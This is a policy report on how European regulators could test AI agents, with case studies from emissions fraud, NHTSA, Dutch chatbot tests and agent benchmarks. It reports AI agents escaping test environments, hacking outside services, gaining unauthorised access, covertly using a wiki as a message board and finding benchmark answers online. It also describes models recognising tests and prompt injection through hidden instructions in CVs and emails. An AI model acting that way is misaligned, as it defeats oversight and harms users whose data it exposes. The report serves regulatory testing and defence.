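In 2025 the Commission consulted the public on revising the regulation. The Product Compliance Institute's *Revision of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* (2025) lists problems including understaffing, difficulties with testing facilities and too little specialist knowledge of products that use new technology. The European Economic and Social Committee, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, reached a similar view in April 2026 and attributed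 the problems to enforcement rather than the rules. Its *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* recommends predictable funding, a stronger European enforcement capacity, and revisions that address the particular features of AI.

Some of this may happen. Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) describes a draft law with a market surveillance fee and centralised enforcement. The draft targets cheap imports, especially from China, and it is not clear that a fee on parcels would pay for testing software, which is not delivered by parcel.

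National authorities may also overlook the hiring agent because its customers are employers, not the applicants a bad one would harm. Ashton reports that Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, says national authorities concentrate on consumer products and wants a new EU authority to check goods that businesses buy. Orgalim's members would benefit if inspectors caught their cheaper competitors, but its claim about the authorities' focus is plausible.

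### One inspectorate, two ways of working

The Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI), which is to be the Netherlands' contact point under the AI Act, varies its methods according to what it inspects. Its report on 2025, *Toekomstgericht toezicht in een wereld onder spanning*, describes two joint European campaigns, one on equipment for solar panels and one on wireless devices that can interfere with weather radar. Some products failed in each campaign. RDI staff also measured mobile coverage in 36 municipalities.

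To assess the security of fixed internet providers, the same inspectorate sent out questionnaires, studied documents and held interviews on site. This was sensible, since security depends partly on how a firm organises its work. But even with measuring equipment and long experience of testing, the inspectorate turned to documents when it had to judge a complex service run by someone else, and an AI agent is more like that service than like a wireless router.

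RDI also has an AI lab, whose job is to support inspections with evidence that will hold up legally, spot new AI risks early, and take part in public debate. RDI says that in 2025 the lab mostly built up knowledge, supported a trial of the regulatory sandbox, and contributed to workshops and conferences. The inspectorate also worked with UNESCO and the Commission on training in AI supervision, which reached about 700 officials from more than 15 member states. These are reasonable preparations for a law that is mostly not yet in force, but they are still some way from running an agent and defending the result in court.

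### The cars that recognised the test

The best-known failure of the product model involved software. From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose engine software could detect an official emissions test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run, and the air pressure. The steering wheel was a clue because it hardly moves in a laboratory test, where the car's wheels turn on rollers. When the inputs matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs.

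Outsiders discovered the fraud without looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, wanted to show that diesel cars could be clean by testing cars sold in the United States, where limits were stricter than in Europe. It gave a team at West Virginia University roughly $50,000 to measure the emissions of three cars in ordinary driving. The team drove each car with portable measuring equipment in the back.

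On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat's were 5 to 20 times, while a BMW's mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers at California's official laboratory. Neither result would have proved much alone, because hills, weather or faulty equipment could have explained the high road readings, and everyone expected the cars to pass in the laboratory. Together, the results showed that something about the Volkswagens changed outside the laboratory.

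The results appeared in May 2014, and Volkswagen did not admit the deception until September 2015. In between, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars, found that their emissions were still too high, and designed further tests to find out why. Volkswagen confessed after the regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

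Approval authorities had missed the software for years because their procedure could not detect it. The test followed a published pattern of speeds, which took about 20 minutes in Europe, so manufacturers knew it in advance. A European carmaker could choose which country approved its model, and it paid the company that carried out the test. The authority compared the result with the limit and had no routine reason to examine the engine's software or test the car on the road.

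EU law had since 2007 banned "defeat devices", such as software that weakens a car's emissions controls outside official tests. The Commission's own research centre had measured high diesel emissions on the road by 2011. But a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that national authorities had not searched for defeat devices before the Volkswagen scandal broke in 2015. About 11 million of the company's cars worldwide had the software.

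The EU responded by adding road tests to the approval procedure and giving the Commission power to test cars and fine manufacturers itself. It also required member states to test cars already on sale, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations. D'Angelo and colleagues find that product inspection generally lacks a minimum of this kind.

Providers of AI agents could cheat predictable tests as the carmaker did in the affair. If every authority used the same two hundred invented CVs, a dishonest provider could write software to recognise them, and it wouldn't need that software if the model itself could detect that it was being tested. Better testing need not be expensive. A university team with a modest budget found what the official laboratories had missed by testing under different conditions. But the carmaker confessed only under pressure from regulators that could keep its cars off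 the market. No authority will have an approval to withhold for the hiring agent, so it would have to threaten to withdraw the agent from sale.

### What happened when driving software reached the road

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has more experience than any EU product inspectorate with software that acts in the world. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard sets a test for how well software drives. But the agency can seek a recall without such a test if it can show that a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

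In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involved self-driving systems or driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. They had one day to report the most serious crashes. The agency needed the data to assess the risk of these systems. Before the order, it had depended largely on complaints, news reports and whatever companies chose to tell it.

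The crash reports have gaps that any authority collecting incident reports from AI providers would also face. Some companies receive crash data from their cars over a mobile connection, while others hear of a crash only if a customer complains, so a company with better data can appear to have less safe cars. The order also does not require companies to report miles driven, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

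Companies can also leave facts out of their reports to regulators. In October 2023 a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. A year later the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

The longest case concerns Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after 11 crashes into or near stopped emergency vehicles. In December 2023, 28 months later, Tesla recalled more than two million cars, although it did not accept the agency's analysis. The remedy was an over-the-air software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers.

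NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the case in April 2024. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. The same day, it opened a new investigation into whether the update worked, citing further crashes and preliminary tests its staff had run on updated cars. The agency could check a software fix itself because it has a vehicle test centre in Ohio. But the original case rested mainly on crashes, and people had died in some of them before the agency had enough evidence to act.

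Auditors have criticised the office that runs these investigations. In 2015 the US transport department's inspector general examined how NHTSA had missed faulty ignition switches in General Motors cars. Some of the staff who interpreted statistical results told the auditors that they had no training in statistics. A second audit, in 2023, found that the office had modernised its data systems but did not meet its own deadlines for investigations. These findings concerned vehicle defects in general, so software alone does not explain the delays in the Autopilot case.

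NHTSA hired specialists and set up a small office for automation safety in 2023. According to press reports, the office had about seven people in early 2025, and about three of them then lost their jobs in government-wide cuts. The agency lost more than a quarter of its total staff that year, mostly through offers of paid departure. After an election, a European authority can also quickly lose specialist capacity that took years to build.

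The government also loosened the reporting rules. From June 2025 companies had five days rather than one to report serious crashes, and no longer had to report some less serious ones involving driver assistance. The government said this removed paperwork that did not help safety. A five-day report may well be more accurate than one written overnight, but the crashes companies no longer had to report could have shown a pattern before anyone was badly hurt.

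The agency still opened new investigations. In October 2025 it began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the company's more advanced system had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. The same month it began to examine whether robotaxis from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, drove past stopped school buses. In January 2026 it opened another Waymo case after a robotaxi struck a child near a school in California.

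In the school bus case, some of the best evidence came from cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas. The school district reported at least 19 illegal passes, including several after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, about two months after the investigation began. The rule was simple and a third party had filmed the breaches, whereas a job applicant rejected by an AI agent has no such recording of what the agent did.

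### How the two kinds of agency compare

NHTSA differs enough from European product inspectorates to need its own column.

| | Data protection authorities | EU product safety agencies | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to laboratories | Few technical staff; some outside contractors and a shared tool for auditing websites | Accredited laboratories under contract; EU testing facilities for a few product types | Its own vehicle test centre, plus contractors |
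| Reliance on standards | Low; they apply broad legal principles case by case | High; the laboratory tests against a published standard | High for brakes or lights, low for driving software |
| Own-initiative work | Often whatever time complaints leave over | Central; authorities choose products by risk | Common, but crashes and complaints usually prompt it |
| Speed | Nine months to almost four years in several cases decided in 2025 | Three months for the 2025 border operation; longer for disputed cases | Two months to the Waymo school bus recall; 28 months to the Autopilot recall |
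| Sanctions | Orders and fines, occasionally of hundreds of millions of euros | Correction, withdrawal and recall; fines under national law | Recalls and civil penalties |

These speeds are examples rather than averages, and they partly reflect how hard the cases were. A laboratory can establish in an afternoon that a cooker fails a safety test, while Hamburg's data protection authority had to decide what counts as a proper explanation for rejecting a credit card application. NHTSA slowed down as its cases became harder to settle with a laboratory test. It had no standard for good driving, so it had to collect reports of hundreds of crashes and argue about what they had in common.

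Product agencies are used to choosing their own targets, buying anonymously and paying a laboratory, all of which agent testing requires. Data protection authorities are more used to arguing about fairness without a standard, and their largest fines are big enough to get a board's attention. The Dutch plan to have the country's data protection authority and RDI coordinate AI supervision therefore looks better than supervision by either body alone, provided that they share cases.

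### Which assumptions fail for agents

When authorities test a sample of a product, they assume the units are identical, but each employer sets up the hiring agent differently, with its own instructions, email account and permissions. An authority could therefore test the provider's default settings and a few common variations, as laboratories do with products that come in several models.

The laboratory also needs to run each test many times, because an agent's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose the agent obeys a hidden instruction in one run out of a hundred, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in 20 runs is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. The laboratory would need about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one failure. That is practical if software can carry out and score the runs, but a person would take a long time to read 300 traces.

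A hosted agent's version does not stay fixed either. The EU's framework for product law focuses on when a product first goes on the market. Ashton notes that a 2022 Commission evaluation already found this focus awkward for goods that people repair or recycle. A laboratory can keep a failed cooker in case the manufacturer disputes the result, but it cannot keep a hosted agent. It has only a recording of the test runs, which must be complete enough to serve as the evidence.

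The most serious gap is still the lack of a standard for how an agent should behave. NHTSA's record suggests that an authority can work without one if the law lets it act on risk, as the AI Act does to some extent, but that this takes longer and needs stronger evidence.

Other parts of the model apply to AI agents unchanged. Authorities can still choose a type of agent to test based on risk, buy it under an invented name, and share the cost with a dozen other countries. Faults are easier to correct than in physical goods, because the provider can update every customer's agent at once, whereas many owners of a recalled cooker never hear about the recall. But as the Tesla case shows, an update that reaches everyone may still not solve the problem, so someone has to test the agent again.

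### The case for hiring the experts

The best argument for having product inspectors regulate AI agents is that they have never needed to understand most of what they regulate. An official can take a dangerous cooker off the market without being a combustion engineer. The laboratory supplies the expertise, and the seller, who profits from the product and knows it best, has to show that it is safe.

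Article 16 of the AI Act puts a similar burden on providers of high-risk systems, who must demonstrate on a reasoned request that their systems meet the requirements. The authority could hire a university team to run the hiring agent on matched CVs and send the provider the results. If CVs with foreign names kept ranking lower, the provider would have to find the reason and fix it, or show that the test was wrong. The authority would not have to work out whether the cause was the model, the instructions or the web search. One or two officials who understand procurement and evidence might be enough to manage such a case, a much smaller demand than a permanent team of AI engineers.

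West Virginia University's grant shows that a small contract can achieve a lot. The British scheme shows that a central body can arrange expertise for hundreds of local ones. An authority that buys tests can also change laboratories when the technology changes, instead of having to retrain its own specialists.

But the burden of proof shifts less than this suggests, because the authority still has to defend its contractor's test. Volkswagen disputed the road test results for more than a year, even though the regulators had their own engineers. An authority without engineers would be tempted to settle for a promise and a software update.

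The authority also has to know which tests to order. It can ask a laboratory for "the standard test" of a barbecue because a committee of specialists has already decided what to measure. For an agent, the authority must specify in the contract which tasks to run, with which tools, how often, and what counts as a failure. If it leaves those choices to the laboratory, it hands over much of the judgement that the law gave it. Copying them from the provider's test plan may repeat the mistake of the emissions laboratories, which measured exactly what the manufacturer had prepared for.

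## Cases in which regulators tested AI systems themselves

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tested AI chatbots at least three times since 2024. It had no laboratory standard to follow, so it wrote the questions itself and decided what would count as a failure. The tests show that a generalist authority can judge an AI system by its behaviour, but all three were research and none involved an agent. The main case involving agents is that of the EU's AI Office, which ran them in an international research exercise in 2025.

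### Nine companion apps

The first test covered nine popular apps that offer virtual friendship or therapy. According to *In het kort* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of its half-yearly report on AI risks, the testers examined whether an app was open and consistent about being AI, how it reacted to mental health problems, and what it did in a crisis. On 21 October 2024 a tester asked a "therapist" character in one app whether it was a person. The app answered that it was a "100% real live person" and denied being a chatbot.

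In the crisis test, the user hinted at a crisis in words, hinted at it through an action, or stated it openly. The testers recorded whether the app then pointed the user to a source of help, and the apps hardly ever did.

A yes-or-no criterion like this is easy to apply and hard to dispute, because two officials reading the same reply will nearly always agree on whether it mentions a helpline. Other findings required more judgement. Dutch News' *Companion, therapy chatbots can be "addictive and damaging"* (2025) reports that the apps answered less well in Dutch than in English, and that some replies to users with mental health problems were inappropriate or dangerous. An authority would need someone with clinical knowledge to defend the finding about inappropriate or dangerous replies against a company's psychologists.

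The authority never disclosed which apps it had tested, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025), so it did not have to defend its testing. Leaving out the names may be acceptable in a general warning, but users could not tell which apps had failed. The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation already applied, but no Dutch authority could yet enforce it.

### Voting advice

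Before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the authority tested whether chatbots could give reliable voting advice. As Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) describe in *Fact check*, it wrote 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, gave them to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and asked for advice. It compared their advice with that of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online tools that match voters to parties using 30 questions.

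The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56 percent of cases. For one chatbot the share was above 80 percent, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The chatbots almost never suggested the farmers' party BBB or the Christian Democrats, even for profiles that matched those parties' views.

Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. As a rough comparison, if the chatbots had matched every profile to the party it was written for, any two parties together would have come first in 2/15 of cases, or about 13 percent, rather than 56 percent. That number of parties would make 3,000 profiles, or 12,000 answers if each chatbot saw each profile once, so the gap is far too big for random variation between answers to explain.

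The test was still open to two objections. It used two existing voting tools as the benchmark, but their makers also had to choose which issues to include and how to weigh them. Real voters might also ask vaguer questions or mention only one issue. A company could have raised either objection in court, but neither would easily explain why a chatbot ignored a party when the voter profile was copied from that party's views.

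The authority could not establish the cause. Its project manager, Joost van der Burgt, suggested that a language model tends to choose the party that looks like a safe choice for one side of the political spectrum. But he also told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that neither the authority nor the public could work out exactly why a chatbot gave a certain answer. Tests from outside usually have this limit. It mattered little here because the authority only wanted to warn voters, but it would matter more if the authority had to tell a company what to repair.

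Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued a report examining risks of using AI chatbots* (2025) records that the inquiry ended with the report on 21 October, eight days before the vote. Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to decline requests for voting advice, as they already do with questions about improvised weapons. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government pointed out that the AI Act treats systems used to influence voters as high-risk. It added that existing national law gave it too little basis to regulate chatbots as voting aids.

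The authority ran a similar test before the municipal elections of March 2026. It issued the resulting warning on 12 March, according to NL Times' *voting aid*, a page that collects the newspaper's reports on the subject. According to Beeble, a company blog, the authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral, and fewer than 1 percent of their recommendations named a specific local party. Local parties often win a significant share of the vote in Dutch municipalities. The second test asked about a different kind of election, so it can't show whether the companies had fixed the problem found in the first, but it suggests that a team can adapt such a test within a few months.

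Even with full powers, the Dutch authority probably could not act against these companies as AI providers today. Each makes both the chatbot and its model, so the AI Office normally supervises them. The Dutch results could still support a reasoned request to that office.

### Tests that led to decisions

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited press reports and its own tests of the app, which showed that Replika gave replies unsuitable for children and did not block users who said they were under age. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million, partly because the app had lacked any way to check users' ages.

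An official could discover the missing age check by opening an account and typing a few sentences. The app had no check that could have worked, so the finding didn't depend on how often the chatbot gave a particular answer. Authorities should be able to find similar faults in agents fairly easily. For example, if the hiring agent emails applicants without disclosing that software wrote the messages, a single test recruitment would reveal it.

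A case against the hotel comparison site Trivago required much more analysis. Australia's consumer authority sued the company in 2018 for misleading people about which hotel offers were cheapest. Trivago's own data showed that its algorithm had ranked a more expensive offer first in 66.8 percent of listings where a cheaper one was available. The court found against Trivago in 2020 and imposed a penalty of A$44.7 million in 2022. The authority had to litigate, with experts on both sides, to turn a pattern in the algorithm's output into a finding that survived an appeal.

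The British data protection authority has examined tools much closer to the hiring agent. In 2024 it published the results of voluntary audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The audits led to almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted fully or in part. The authority normally conducts such audits by reading policies and interviewing staff, and it did not publish results from matched CVs. It therefore learned that a tool guessed ethnicity, but not how much the guess changed an applicant's ranking.

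Some governments have put technical staff in a shared service. France's PEReN is a group of government data scientists who work for several regulators. In 2025 it joined the data protection authority CNIL, the national cybersecurity agency and the research institute Inria in PANAME, a project to build software that checks whether an AI model reveals personal data from its training. A tool like this could spare many authorities from writing their own, although it tests what a model has memorised, not what an agent does.

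The European Commission has a comparable body for large platforms, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023. Its researchers study how recommendation systems choose the posts and videos people see, and they support the Commission in the cases it decides under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's announcements seldom make clear how much of the evidence came from the centre's experiments and how much from the platforms' documents.

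### The warning about OpenClaw

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned people about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that users install on a computer and connect to email, files and online services. The authority advised people not to use OpenClaw or similar experimental agents on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. Security Management reproduced the warning in *AP waarschuwt voor grote beveiligingsrisico’s bij AI-agents*.

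One reason the authority gave was that about a fifth of the available plug-ins contained malware, for example to steal passwords or cryptocurrency. It also said that hidden instructions in websites, emails or chat messages could make the agent hand over accounts or reveal private messages. Attackers could exploit critical flaws in the software to take control of a whole computer remotely, and users who set the software up badly could expose their own data.

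The authority does not seem to have gathered any of this evidence through its own tests. It attributed the list of risks to recent findings by security experts around the world and mentioned no tests by its staff. Relying on outside findings was a sensible way to issue a quick warning. A member of parliament, prompted by a newspaper article, had asked the government about OpenClaw only six days before the warning (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)*, 2026). If independent researchers had already found the malware, the authority had little reason to spend weeks finding it again.

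OpenClaw would still have been unusually easy for an authority to test. Anyone can download the software, so the authority wouldn't have needed the developer's cooperation. It could have installed one version on a spare computer, connected it to a dummy mailbox and sent it an email containing a hidden instruction. Unlike with a hosted agent, it could also have kept that version as evidence, though the language model OpenClaw relied on might have been hosted elsewhere and changed without notice.

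The authority also called on the EU to clarify that the AI Act covers autonomous agents. In April 2026 the Dutch government answered that the rules on high-risk uses, transparency and underlying models already cover them, and repeated the authority's advice to be very cautious with OpenClaw. But a general assistant on a home computer may fall outside the high-risk rules, so a successful test might not have given any authority grounds to take it off the market.

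The Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, has worked with the data protection authority on customer service chatbots. In its call for comments, the ACM said that both authorities had received reports of problems and wanted to hear from companies, researchers and consumers before publishing draft guidelines. Such comments can reveal what annoys people, such as a bot that pretends to be human, but are less likely to show what happens if a customer tries to trick an agent into paying a refund.

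### The AI Office has run agents

The AI Office is the only authority with enforcement powers under the AI Act that is publicly known to have run agent evaluations. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes an exercise to test agents by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study advanced AI. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part. In such evaluations, an agent typically uses software tools to try to find a weakness in a simulated computer system over many steps.

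This exercise shows that, more than a year before it gained its enforcement powers over models, the EU's AI Office had staff who could operate an agent and record what it did. But the exercise was joint research in which specialist institutes shared the test design, and nobody had to prove to a court that a provider had broken the law.

In September 2026, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and had earlier received access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to approved partners because of its hacking abilities, so ENISA needed the company's approval to test it.

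The EU's cybersecurity watchdog got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic had promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had already published tests of an earlier version, including simulated multi-step cyberattacks, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. At about that time, the AI Office was still negotiating with Anthropic without success, though OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

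It isn't clear what ENISA's tests can be used for. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had disclosed which configuration the agency received, and different safeguards can produce different results. It was also unclear what would happen if the agency found a serious problem. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so the AI Office would have to use the findings in its own case or repeat the tests.

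### The first information requests

The AI Office began its enforcement work by sending formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the most capable ones, received extra questions.

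The Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules, and a smaller group of leading developers to answer questions about safety and security. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the safety and security questions in a Euractiv interview, published as *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stopped people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release.

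*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) links the timing of the requests to several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. But the Commission did not initially confirm that OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

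By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about incidents from the summer, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing.

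Starting with documents was reasonable, because an official can't learn how a company guards its servers by querying its model. Documents may even be the best evidence of a past escape, since running the agent again might produce a different result. The AI Office therefore needs the company's trace of the original run, not just a written account of what happened. Companies also have some reason to answer accurately, because a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

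The European Commission's policy is also to start with documents where possible. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with providers the Commission's "first tool of choice". If those dialogues are not enough, the Commission may use its formal powers, which include demanding access to a model and evaluating it. The enforcement steps made public by late November 2026 were requests and discussions, and none was a formal evaluation that led to a decision.

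The drawback is that somebody else has to notice the problem first. According to Cornelißen's timeline, in September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board, and researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. The public learned of both cases from the company or outside researchers, not from an authority's tests.

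The AI Office is preparing to do more testing. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and his work includes supporting model evaluation, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, and one contract is reserved for evaluating the safety and security of agents. National authorities can call on the same panel of 60 independent experts as the AI Office, but the agent evaluation contract is for the AI Office itself.

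### What no authority has been shown to test

The Dutch authority could test chatbots without special access because each test needed only a question and an answer. An agent also takes actions between the question and the answer, and little has been published about regulators testing those actions.

| Part of an agent's behaviour | Why the chatbot tests did not cover it | Closest published work by an authority |
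|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | A voter profile led to advice, with no job to complete | The AI Office's cybersecurity exercise |
| Use of tools | The testers judged text, not actions | The same exercise |
| Actions in a user's accounts | The chatbots had no mailbox or files to manage for the voter | The OpenClaw warning, based on other people's research |
| Hostile web content | The testers did not plant hidden instructions | The OpenClaw warning, based on other people's research |

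Authorities may have run tests that they have not published. A market surveillance authority that buys an agent under a false name has good reason to keep the purchase secret until the case is over. Authorities have also had little reason to test agents under the high-risk rules, which do not apply yet. They may still be able to test agents despite the lack of published cases, but none can yet cite a method that a provider has challenged unsuccessfully.

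The Dutch authority's voting test would be a good starting point for testing the hiring agent with matched CVs. Officials would also need a fixed benchmark, but theirs would be easier to set, because two CVs that differ only in the name should rank about equally. A small team with a paid account could probably run this test.

The design would fail once the agent searched the web, because it would find either nothing about the invented applicants or a real person with the same name. If it emailed an applicant about a missing certificate, someone would have to reply on the applicant's behalf, and the replies for both applicants in a pair would have to match. Otherwise the officials could not tell whether the name or the reply caused a lower ranking.

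## What experiments show about testing agents

Researchers avoid the problems of testing agents on real websites and real people by inventing the employer, the mailbox, the web pages and the people who answer the emails. They therefore know what the agent could see and can start every run from the same point. Most published experiments come from universities, AI companies and specialist institutes, but a regulator would follow much the same procedure.

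### An agent test, step by step

An authority might want to know whether a hidden instruction in one CV can make a hiring agent send other applicants' files to a stranger.

The testers first write down what counts as a failure. "The agent must protect personal data" is too vague to score. "The agent must not send any applicant's file to an address outside the employer's" is much better, but it leaves unclear whether the agent fails if it opens the files without sending them, or if it tries to send them and the mail software blocks the message. The testers should settle these cases before the first run, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose whichever definition gives a clear result.

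Next they build the test environment. For the hiring agent, this could consist of a mailbox, a folder of CVs for invented applicants, some web pages about them, and a mail server that accepts outgoing messages but never delivers them. A fixed script can answer the agent's emails for the applicants, giving the same reply for both applicants in a matched pair.

The tasks should look like ordinary work, such as ranking applicants for a warehouse job and asking about missing certificates. In some tasks, one CV contains a hidden instruction. The control tasks are the same but leave out the instruction. If the agent leaks files in both, the hidden text is not the cause. The testers also vary the wording, language and position of the hidden text, because a test with only one version measures only the agent's response to that version.

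The testers then run each task many times and reset everything between runs, including the agent's memory, so that one run cannot influence the next. They save the trace of every run with the date, the settings and, if they can find it, the model version.

Some scoring takes no judgement, such as when a program compares the addresses on outgoing emails with a list. Deciding whether an email misled an applicant takes a person, or a language model acting as a judge. Finally, the testers check the scoring by reading a sample of traces, including some that the program passed, and by giving the program a few runs in which they know the agent failed.

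Free software exists for much of this work. Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute released as open source in 2024, divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, an agent that attempts them and a scorer. It can start each run in an isolated environment, repeat every task a chosen number of times, and save a log that testers can read step by step in a browser. But its users have to program in Python and supply the invented employer and the definition of failure. It also works best with an agent that another program can call. If the hiring agent is available only through a web page for recruiters, someone has to write software that clicks through the page.

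### What 21,730 runs cost, and what the traces revealed

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the largest public exercise of this kind, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on nine models. They used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Doing the runs one after another could take weeks for a single benchmark, so the team spread them over hundreds of rented virtual machines and finished in hours.

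Costs varied widely around the average. Running the cheapest benchmark once cost $13 on average, and the most expensive cost over $450. The team skipped one expensive model on the most expensive benchmark because it expected a bill of about $20,000. On the same web tasks, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

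The scores alone would not have revealed some of the most important behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the traces for particular kinds of conduct, then checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. On a benchmark of web tasks, an agent that declined to answer and one that leaked a customer's card details would both score zero, though the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator.

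The traces also exposed faults in the tests. On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of the tasks they failed. An official who saw only the failure rate might blame the provider for a broken test. After paying for the runs, the team also discovered that one customer service agent's instructions contained examples taken from the benchmark, and had to discard all of that agent's results.

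### When the scoring is wrong

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of validity, and a test that lacks either can mislead. "Task validity" means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability the test should measure. "Outcome validity" means that the scorer reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The paper turns both into a checklist for people who build tests that also covers how to report the results.

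A test of the hiring agent could easily lack either. If the invented web contains nothing about the applicants, a bias test can't detect unfair use of search results, no matter how many times it is run. If the scorer checks only the "To" field for a stranger's address, it will pass an agent that puts the stranger in the "Cc" field.

Such errors also occur in carefully built tests. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and a second public leaderboard from their published records. On 41 airline customer service tasks, a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 percentage points. The scorer started only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that did not trigger it. The scorer therefore judged only 51 percent of that agent's runs, and the system recorded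 the rest as failures. When Liu scored the missing runs under the same rule, the agent's accuracy rose from 30 to 43 percent and the gap disappeared.

Part of that increase exposes another weakness, because some of the tasks required the agent to leave the database unchanged, so an agent could pass them by doing nothing. But in 23 of the rescued runs, the task required a change to the database, and the agent had made it.

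Liu also found that the leaderboard had counted some model calls twice. This exactly doubled the reported token use and cost in 70 of the 134 runs with logs. One of these runs was listed at $149.98 but had cost $74.99. The $40,000 total that Kapoor and colleagues reported may be too high if they calculated it from the same records.

The errors in the traces should worry an authority most. To work out the right answer, the scorer performed the correct actions in the same simulated system the agent had used, and the system recorded them as the agent's own. This affected 68 percent of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, but the record contained the full correct sequence. If an authority presented such a trace as evidence, the provider's lawyer could discredit the whole file by pointing to actions the agent never took.

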